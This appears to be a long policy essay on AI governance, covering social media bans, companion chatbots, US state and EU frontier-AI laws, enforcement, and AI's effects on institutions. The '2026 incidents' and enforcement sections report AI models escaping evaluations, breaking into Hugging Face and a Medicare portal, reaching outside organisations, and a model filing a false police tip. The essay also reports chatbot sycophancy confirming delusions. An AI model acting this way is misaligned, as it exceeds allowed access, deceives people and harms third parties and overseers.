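The Australian and European rules could show whether limits on social media reduce depression, self-harm or lost sleep. According to The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026), eSafety's results come from a two-year study. Because teenagers' mental health could change for other reasons, researchers will need more than a comparison of Australian teenagers before and after the rule. They could compare children just under 16 with those just over 16, or compare countries that adopt similar rules at different times, since Britain, France, Spain and several others have moved toward them.

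Weak enforcement could make it hard to learn from the Australian rule whether social media harms children. The rule reduced the share of children using social media by 4.4 percentage points. If giving it up improves a child's mental health by 0.1 standard deviations, the average would improve by only 0.0044 standard deviations, and a survey would need about 800,000 children in each group to have a good chance of detecting that. Some children may also have cut back without quitting, which would make the effect larger. Even so, if Australia reports no improvement in mental health while four in five children still use the platforms, that will be very weak evidence that the platforms are harmless.

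A rule that sharply reduced social media use among whole groups of friends would give a clear answer. If teenagers' mental health then improved more than in similar places without the rule, the years of inaction harmed them. If a large fall in use lasting several years made no difference, the worst fears about teenagers were mistaken, though this would not settle the argument about politics or violence.

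### Companion chatbots

Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Companion chatbots, which act as a friend, partner or confidant, are the closest parallel to social media, and they also spread quickly. In a 2025 survey of American teenagers by Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, 72% had tried one and about half used one regularly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, as did the harm from sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with users, including those who are losing touch with reality.

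| | Driverless cars | Social media feeds | Companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical harm | A crash | Lost sleep, low mood, hostility | Dependence, isolation, confirmed delusions |
| Can outsiders see it? | Yes | Seldom | Seldom, since the conversations are private |
| Best record of the cause | Sensor data | Company data on what users saw | A transcript of the conversation |
| What keeps people using it | Convenience | Friends who use it too | Attachment to the chatbot |

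It is also hard to tell whether chatbots harm ordinary users. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and found that those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

In extreme cases, harm is easier to attribute to a chatbot than to a social media feed. If a teenager dies after months of talking to a chatbot, the family may find everything it wrote. The company will also have more trouble claiming Section 230 protection, because its own product wrote the words. Character.AI, a leading maker of companion chatbots, faced a lawsuit in 2024 over the death of a 14-year-old boy in Florida. In November 2025, about three years after its launch, it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and it agreed to settle the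 case two months later. That was much faster than the response to social media, though it still followed a death.

Children who lose access to social media might turn to chatbots instead. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports no statistically significant change in Australian children's use of AI chatbots. But their use of social media barely fell either, so few children had to look for a replacement.

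Other AI products share some of these features. A personal assistant that chooses what news its owner reads could shift opinions as X's algorithm did, and nobody else would see the selection. An AI tutor might leave pupils less able to work alone, which teachers would notice only years later. Companies could release such products to some schools or regions a year before others, so that researchers could compare people who have them with people who don't. Facebook did this with colleges by accident, and it gave researchers some of the best evidence they have about social media.

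## How institutions have responded to AI so far

Governments took most of two decades to act on social media feeds, but they have moved faster on the most advanced AI models. When Alexander replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in mid-2025, no bill on catastrophic misalignment had become law. A year later, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on catastrophic risks from AI, and the European Union was about to gain the power to fine the companies that make the leading models. These legislatures acted before any AI catastrophe, which counts in the optimists' favour, since Congress acted on boilers, cars and medicines only after a disaster or a scandal. But officials still have to enforce these laws, and even then the laws may prevent little harm.

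### Three state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the country's first safety law for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) summarises these as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to the National Law Review, these developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. That duty addresses one of Alexander's main worries, that a laboratory will rely on a model nobody outside has examined.

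New York and Illinois followed the same pattern, with shorter deadlines and some additions. New York is creating an office in its financial regulator that can write detailed rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
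|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, final version March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from January 2028 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

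All three laws are weaker than some legislators wanted. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators then cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. New York's final law is also narrower and less punitive than the version its legislature passed in June 2025, according to Fisher Phillips. These compromises may have been necessary to pass any law at all. But SB 53's narrower reporting rules exclude some near misses, and pilots' reports of near misses helped make aviation safer.

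Auditors in Illinois have a reason to be lenient with AI developers, as inspectors did with steamboat owners under the steamboat act of 1838. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report. But the developer still hires the auditor, who may lose next year's contract by finding too many faults.

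### Delay in Europe and a dispute in Washington

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers far more than catastrophic risk. It bans nine practices. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, eight of the bans took effect in February 2025, and the ninth takes effect in December 2026 and covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Act also sets duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who gets a loan.

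The duties for standalone systems such as these were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment postponing them came into force, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They now start in December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products start in August 2028, a year later than planned. The law firm CMS attributes the change to late technical standards and guidance and to slow national authorities. Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their main point of contact.

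The delay has a reasonable defence, since making companies meet unfinished standards would have imposed costs on them while giving job applicants little protection. But governments had set the deadline themselves and then failed to prepare for it. In terms of the stages of delay, they had decided on the rules but could not yet enforce them. Even the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of companies, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), and argues that the EU mainly bought itself time.

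The US federal government has threatened state AI laws but has not yet replaced them. According to Mondaq, President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws inconsistent with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws on the development of AI models. A safety group said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

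Senate negotiators went further in September. Their draft would also override state laws, but it would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Overriding state laws could therefore strengthen oversight, because a federal regulator that could block a dangerous model would have more power than any state in the table. The danger is that Congress passes the override and weakens or drops the rest. If a three-year bar on state laws began in 2027 and covered Illinois, it would prevent the state's first audits in 2028.

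### The incidents of 2026

The new rules faced an early test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then said that its model Claude had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Gao reports that a member of the European Parliament who had helped write the AI Act complained that the EU learned of OpenAI's breach from a company blog post.

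California's law had been in force for six months, but it did little to expose the breach. Mission Local reports that the details were made public by OpenAI and by outside investigators who had agreed not to examine whether the company responded properly to what it knew. The law, SB 53, requires companies to report only certain incidents that happen outside an evaluation. The Office of Emergency Services said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Leaving out incidents during evaluations is a serious gap, because a model can do real damage if it escapes a test.

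Two other incidents took even longer to come to light. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". In July, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

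A legal deadline would have shortened only part of these delays. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident. It can cut a three-month delay to about two weeks if the company notices a breach on the first day, but it hardly helps if noticing takes eleven weeks. The reports also go to state officials, so a foreign government or a local police force would still depend on someone passing on the news.

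Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as it announced in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In August it admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. These incidents were close to the ideal size for learning because they did little lasting damage but alarmed several governments. They also show that outsiders still depend heavily on what AI companies choose to tell them.

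### Has anyone enforced the rules?

The European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine the makers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with annual sales of $10 billion, the 3% maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. But the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By comparison, the FDA had 239 inspectors and chemists to search for one poisonous medicine in 1937.

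The unit's parent body, the AI Office, has still moved quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman warned that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's breaches, but the AI Office found them insufficient and demanded more (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, though its spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

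Those investigations may fail because the Act exempts research and both breaches happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the breaches might still count as a failure to assess risks, but some lawyers doubt that the Act extends that far. The duty to report incidents is also uncertain, and Hennis (2026) suggests in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI told the Commission about a serious incident when it was not clearly required to.

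California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company. He accuses it of knowingly testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026) and of making deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

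The lawsuit came four months after the breach became public, which is very fast compared with responses to earlier technologies. It also supports Bennett Moses's argument that existing law often covers new devices, because it relies on public nuisance, a much older idea than SB 53. But the claims are unproven, and OpenAI may win.

There is less evidence about SB 53 itself. Within six weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken it when it released a coding model. OpenAI disagreed, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Fortune (2026). In another complaint in September, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated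 California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so watchdog groups can't sue under it.

None of this shows that the laws have prevented harm. A company may have delayed a risky release because it feared a fine, but nobody outside the company would know. It may also have published a safety framework that describes what it was already doing. To tell the difference, researchers would need to see decisions that changed because of the law. SB 53 exempts incident reports and companies' internal risk assessments from public records requests, according to the California Legislature, so some of the best evidence is confidential. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, as it did with pilots, but it also makes it hard to check whether the state is using what it learns.

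### Weaknesses in cryptography

A more encouraging case came with the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), which announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies made their discoveries separately. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

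Their secrecy was a response to the danger, since Anthropic had been open about smaller discoveries. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained how Claude had found better attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a reduced version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish the details without helping criminals.

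The companies handled this far better than the summer's breaches. They warned a government before any known attack, and replacement standards already existed. That was partly luck, because governments and cryptographers had prepared the standards out of fear of quantum computers, and they happened to help against this threat too. Wildavsky would have called this resilience, although the work began as anticipation.

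Still, the outcome depended on two companies behaving responsibly. SB 53 requires developers to report incidents, but it is unclear whether a mathematical discovery counts as one. If two laboratories found such weaknesses separately, a third may find them too and keep quiet. Banks, hospitals and government offices have to replace their old cryptography before that happens. Slow adoption of a new technology can give regulators time to respond, but here the new technology is the defence, so delay gives attackers more time.

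### Progress on resilience

Some of the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommended in 2025 have become law.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reports of serious incidents | In force in California, starting in New York and Illinois in January 2027 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | In force in California, starting in Illinois in January 2027 |
| Independent audits | Starting in Illinois in January 2028 |
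| Sharing information about cyberattacks | Existing federal law, which a House draft would extend to 2035 |

The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and a tool for public complaints, and Illinois must create a way for the public to report incidents, according to Illinois Senate Democrats. This progress came sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor's gloomy account of American government in May 2026 might suggest, but the states made most of it. At the federal level, the House draft that would extend the law on cyberattacks would also suspend state AI laws, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

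The enacted measures also cost governments little. They require AI companies to write documents, hire auditors and protect employees who speak up. They do not pay a rural hospital to replace its old software or a school to train its staff to recognize phishing. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience depends on that kind of work. In August 2026 a group of companies signed a letter predicting more frequent and more complicated cyberattacks using AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, but a letter does not fund that work.

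### What would count as success by the end of 2028

Measured by the three tests, the response came before any catastrophe but too late to prevent several smaller incidents. It is too soon to say whether the response is sufficient, because the main investigations are unfinished and two of the three state laws have not taken effect. The burden on companies seems bearable so far, but delay harms other people, such as applicants rejected by faulty software before Europe's rules for high-risk AI take effect.

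The next two years should provide better evidence. The standards below are strict enough that institutions could fail them.

| Evidence | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting times | Companies detect serious incidents within days and tell regulators and victims within 72 hours | Governments still learn of breaches months later, or from a blog post |
| Audit findings | The first Illinois audits identify specific faults, and companies correct them | Summaries are too vague to check, or a federal law cancels the audits |
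| Penalties | Regulators take well-documented violations to a decision, with penalties that large companies notice | Violations end in more requests for information |
| Europe's high-risk duties | They start in December 2027 with standards and inspectors ready | Governments postpone them again |
| Cryptography | Essential services replace weak algorithms before anyone exploits them | Attackers get there first |

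Two years without an AI catastrophe would be much weaker evidence than any of these, because even if the chance of one were 5% a year, there would be about a 90% chance of getting through both years without one. An absence of penalties is also ambiguous, because it could mean either that companies obey the law or that nobody checks.

Incident counts need similar care, since a rise may only mean that companies have become better at noticing incidents. California must begin publishing annual anonymised reports on incidents by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips, and officials could compare the incidents they receive with those that outside researchers find. For example, companies might report 40 incidents in a year, while researchers working separately find 20 that the law should cover. If ten of those 20 were also among the 40, companies would be reporting about half of all such incidents,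 and the true total would be around 80. The real share would probably be lower, because conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear on both lists.

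## Whether AI weakens or changes the institutions that must adapt

The European unit that evaluates AI models is small, so it has good reason to use AI in its own work. Earlier regulators rarely depended on the technology they regulated. People inspected steamboats and voted for the car safety act of 1966, and the machines they regulated could not do that work for them. If AI takes over much of the work of officials, judges, journalists and researchers, the institutions that are supposed to control it will change, and they may get better at controlling it or lose the ability to do so.

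### Why governments and firms serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing it. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because institutions depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and most customers get their money from working. Governments need taxes, soldiers, officials and a public that obeys most laws without being forced. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do more than elections to keep governments responsive.

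Governments would have less need of workers' taxes if AI did most of the work. Suppose a government collects $80 billion a year from workers and $20 billion from AI companies. A policy that cuts revenue from workers by 10% and raises revenue from AI companies by 5% would cost the government $7 billion. If the companies paid the $80 billion and workers paid the $20 billion, the same policy would bring in an extra $2 billion. The policy would be no better for workers in the second case, but the government would have a financial reason to favour it.

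Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live off oil. Citizens who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics, and rulers can use oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and the rich. But Norway has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy, probably because it had a strong parliament and courts before it found oil. Governments also try to please pensioners, who do little paid work but vote in large numbers. These examples suggest that good institutions can survive when the state relies somewhat less on its citizens' work and taxes. Neither is a complete test, because Norway still taxes its citizens and needs their labour, and pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves.

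Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy institution to correct a failing one can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people who lost their wages would be supported, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed them. Competition also makes it harder to keep from handing control to AI, since a firm or country that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't.

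All of this is a forecast, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that labour's share of American national income has stayed near 60% for over a century. Jedlička objects that such accounts leave out opposition. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss it, but they predict that AI surveillance and automated security forces will make protest less effective.

### Expertise, decisions and human contact

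In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as courts, universities and the press. They think the damage has already begun, and that AI weakens these institutions even when it works as its makers intended, because it erodes expertise, cuts short decision-making and isolates people from one another.

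Expertise passes from one employee to the next, and each adapts it to new circumstances, but nobody learns a job that AI does. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found some evidence of lost expertise among experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of bowel examinations before the centres introduced AI to help spot growths, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

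Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI moves moral choices from people who have to give reasons to developers who don't. When an insurer's software rejects a claim, the patient may learn that she has to pay but not why. They also argue that automation removes employees who might have objected, and cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false, and whistleblowers who risk their jobs.

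Their evidence that AI isolates people is weaker. In a survey they cite, 42% of workers who had received poor AI-generated work from a colleague came to see that colleague as less trustworthy. But people also lose trust in colleagues who do careless work without AI. The survey shows that using AI badly can damage trust, which isn't enough to show that AI isolates people however they use it.

In April 2026 Paul Horwitz reviewed Hartzog and Silbey's article for Jotwell and discussed a reply by Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, who disclosed that the AI model Claude had helped him draft it. Perlman argued that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they should work. Many people who need a lawyer can't get one, he said, so their alternative to imperfect help from AI is no help. Horwitz liked the article more than Perlman did, but he pointed out that trust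 in institutions and respect for their rules had been declining long before AI, and he saw AI as speeding up that decline.

### Government, courts and public consultations

President Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency in 2025 to cut the federal government. Hartzog and Silbey call it a textbook example of how AI damages institutions. The department used AI to monitor federal employees and to analyse data that agencies had kept separate to protect privacy. This is good evidence that AI can help leaders bypass their staff, but weaker evidence that AI inherently destroys institutions, since these leaders wanted to shrink the agencies anyway.

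Other cases involve ordinary mistakes. FDA employees reported that Elsa, an AI system the agency had adopted, invented studies and misrepresented real ones. In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers in the cases noticed serious errors in them. The judges later told a senator that an intern and a law clerk had used AI to draft the orders, and that the courts had issued them before the usual checks.

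An older Dutch case did far more harm. The tax authority falsely accused about 30,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of software that scored people by risk. In 2017 a lawyer inside the authority warned that it had treated parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors ignored her. Journalists and members of parliament eventually exposed the scandal, and the government resigned in January 2021.

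In all these cases, someone noticed the error without relying on the AI that made it. The FDA's employees knew enough about research to recognise a false study, and the lawyers could look up the law. No one yet knows whether the next generation of officials and lawyers will be able to do the same.

AI can both help and overwhelm officials who run public consultations. In 2025 the British government tried a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and the tool found nearly the same themes as officials did. That could free officials for other work. But a tool that is good at finding common themes may miss a single response from a nurse who has spotted a dangerous gap in the rules. Software can also produce the responses. When American regulators consulted the public about internet rules in 2017, they received over 22 million comments,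 and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Many of the fake comments used repeated text, but a language model can make each one different, so officials may need AI to tell which comments came from people.

### Election spending by AI companies and investors

AI can also affect institutions through the money it makes. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on American elections), favours rapid AI development and lighter regulation. It raised $50.3 million in 2025, according to NOTUS. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife gave $12.5 million each, as did the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz then gave another $25 million, and that Silicon Valley is spending more than ever to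 fend off state rules on AI.

Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed, which tracks such spending, counted $75.8 million raised by the network's three super PACs, of which they had spent $24.7 million. The difference may include pledges and money raised by an affiliated non-profit group. Leading the Future still had $31.5 million at the end of June after giving $20 million to affiliates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

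Some AI money also goes to supporters of regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour stronger safeguards. The two groups took opposite sides on Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who ran for Congress and lost his primary. An article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website reports that 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, one had lost and two were still waiting. But Public First Action's candidates had won every race except Bores's, so both groups probably chose many candidates who would have won anyway.

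Bores's defeat may still frighten other legislators, even if the money didn't decide the race. The cryptocurrency industry spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections, and the next year Congress passed a law on digital currencies that the industry wanted. But neither case is evidence that AI changes institutions in a new way. Tobacco companies influenced legislators without AI, and Illinois passed its AI safety law in July 2026 despite the spending. The money does support Ohm's complaint that optimists pay too little attention to concentrated power.

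### Mathematicians and the next generation

Academic mathematics is a profession with journals, hiring committees and rules about credit, and AI began doing its central task within months. A language model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, and in October OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 problems. These results are strong evidence against Hartzog and Silbey's claim that AI systems rarely produce truly original ideas. But the results also make the argument about expertise more urgent, because people have more reason to hand over work to a machine that does it well.

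*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all had replied before OpenAI's October release.

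We can't estimate from the survey how many will leave. Brandenberger and colleagues distributed it through departments, group chats and word of mouth, and they warn against treating it as rigorous. Worried people may have been more likely to reply. If 1,000 people received it, and nobody who ignored it felt less likely to stay, only about 19% of recipients would feel that way. The researchers also did not ask how far people's chance of staying had fallen or why. Other shocks can have similar effects. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists after the US government changed its research funding in 2025, and found that the share likely to stay in academia had fallen by 22 percentage points in six months.

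In their written answers, respondents described how AI could leave the profession with fewer people. One respondent's first paper came from doing simple but tedious calculations for an older student. That work taught the respondent a great deal and provided a mentor, but AI could now do it. Another feared that a university would rather buy $2,000 worth of AI than pay a postdoctoral researcher $40,000 a year. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar cycle in the economy, in which people stop training for work they expect machines to do, which makes the machines more necessary.

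Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, takes the survey as a sign of a dying field. Daniel Litt, a mathematics professor, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that human mathematical expertise might be lost completely. But many of the more than 20 mathematicians interviewed for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, from prominent professors to incoming graduate students, were optimistic. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, expects AI to produce proofs faster than people can review them. According to The Decoder, he thinks people will still have to decide which results matter and what the field should pursue.

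Mathematics has an advantage over most institutions, because a separate program can check every step of a formal proof, so mathematicians don't have to trust the AI that wrote it. No such program can confirm that a prison sentence is fair. But mathematicians could still become dependent on AI companies, and Coda Story reports fears that the companies will restrict access or charge too much for it. Of the survey respondents with subscriptions, 62% paid for their own and 12% had free access from an AI laboratory. One respondent complained that departments, journals and funders had given too little official guidance. By this account, mathematics is adapting slowly even though its members understand the technology unusually well.

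### AI as a social technology

The opposing view is that institutions and technologies have always changed each other. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that these models are a new way for people to use information that other people have gathered, as writing was before them, and that it is a mistake to see them mainly as intelligent agents.

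Farrell develops the comparison in Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*. Nobody can know enough to run a modern economy or government, so people rely on systems that simplify the world. Prices summarise what millions of buyers and sellers know, and a bureaucracy reduces a population to forms and statistics. Farrell thinks AI may do something similar for written culture. Markets and bureaucracies can be as indifferent to people as any machine and have ruined many lives, but societies could hardly do without them. On this view, the transformation that some people expect from AI began with the Industrial Revolution, and every institution has been part of it.

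Earlier technologies also changed the institutions that later had to deal with them, which weakens the contrast between those technologies and AI. After Gutenberg began printing in the 1450s, reformers used the press to break the Catholic Church's hold on much of Europe. Printing also made possible newspapers and scientific journals, which became ways of catching errors. The telegraph helped create news agencies and let railway managers control trains hundreds of miles away.

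Chicago's grain trade shows how people can correct a system while they depend on it. In the 1850s merchants began to sort wheat into standard grades, so that buyers no longer had to inspect each farmer's sacks. The historian William Cronon describes how grain elevator owners profited by mixing wheat so that it barely met a grade, and how farmers felt cheated. Illinois put state officials in charge of inspection in 1871, and the Supreme Court upheld the state's power to regulate the elevators' prices in 1877. The farmers won partly because they had votes and the state did not rely on the elevator owners to judge the grain.

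AI seems unlikely to remove politics from government, however capable it becomes. Planners have to weigh cheap housing against flood risk and old woodland, and no calculation can show how much woodland a home is worth. Someone has to choose, and those who lose out will object. Farrell expects political struggles over which changes should happen and who benefits, so his account leaves more room for resistance than Kulveit and colleagues' does.

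AI could also make institutions more competent. Software that compared thousands of incident reports might have warned the operators at Three Mile Island about the valve that had stuck open at Davis-Besse. There is also experimental evidence that AI could help with public deliberation. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues trained an AI system to write statements that groups of people with different political opinions could accept. In tests with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups tended to be less divided after the discussion.

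That is a modest advantage over mediators who were not trained professionals. The study also shows only that AI can help a group agree on a statement, which is a small part of democracy. Farrell and Han (2025), in *AI and Democratic Publics*, warn that research on using AI to improve democracy often rests on unstated assumptions about how democracy works. Most of the study's researchers worked for Google DeepMind, and a legislature might hesitate to let one company's model summarise a debate about regulating that company.

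The historical precedents are only partly reassuring. Europe had more than a century of religious wars after printing arrived, although printing was only one of their causes. Printing presses copied what people had written, whereas AI can draft a court's judgment, summarise the objections to it and advise the judge who hears the appeal. If the same model does all three, it can make the same mistake each time, and the appeal may not catch it.

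### Independence and competence

Both sides expect AI to change institutions, and Hartzog and Silbey even say the real power of institutions is their ability to evolve. The two sides disagree about whether institutions can keep correcting their mistakes while they change. To do so, institutions need competence, meaning enough people or independent tools to recognise an error, and independence, meaning the freedom to act on it when a government or supplier would rather they didn't. The Dutch lawyer had the competence but too little power, while a court that nobody can pressure may still miss errors if its staff can no longer check a legal argument.

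Better AI can make up for some of the skill that officials lose by relying on it. Suppose a system makes 50 errors in every 1,000 decisions and experienced officials catch 80% of them, leaving 10. Years later the system makes only 20 errors, but the officials are out of practice and catch 20%, leaving 16. If the system improves to 10 errors and officials still catch 20%, 8 remain, and the public is better off on average than at the start. But those officials could be helpless if the system fails badly or someone tampers with it.

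Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, its share of major corporate decisions, and the complexity of laws. These would measure how much AI does, but not whether people can still overrule it. Laws can also become more complex without AI. The measures below more directly test the ability to correct mistakes.

| What to measure | Encouraging result | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
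| Errors that managers secretly add to AI's work | Staff keep catching most of them | Staff catch fewer each year |
| A trial week without AI | Urgent work continues | Nobody remembers how to do it |
| Appeals against automated decisions | People get reasons, and wrong decisions are reversed quickly | The same model reviews its own decision |
| A regulator's AI supplier | The regulator can switch suppliers or run its own tests | It depends on a company it regulates |
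| Votes on AI rules | Supporters of regulation keep their seats as often as similar colleagues | They lose more often wherever the industry spends money |
| Where public revenue comes from | Governments still depend on many taxpayers | A few AI companies pay for most of the budget |

Some of these tests already exist elsewhere. Airports insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because it worried that autopilots were weakening their flying skills. Courts and regulators could adopt similar tests at little cost, before they become too dependent on AI to go a week without it.

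A fall in the number of people entering a profession gives an earlier warning of decline than a fall in the quality of its work. If nobody joined and 5% of members left each year, about 60% would remain after ten years, all with at least ten years' experience. The profession could appear healthy throughout that decade even though it was training no one to replace them.
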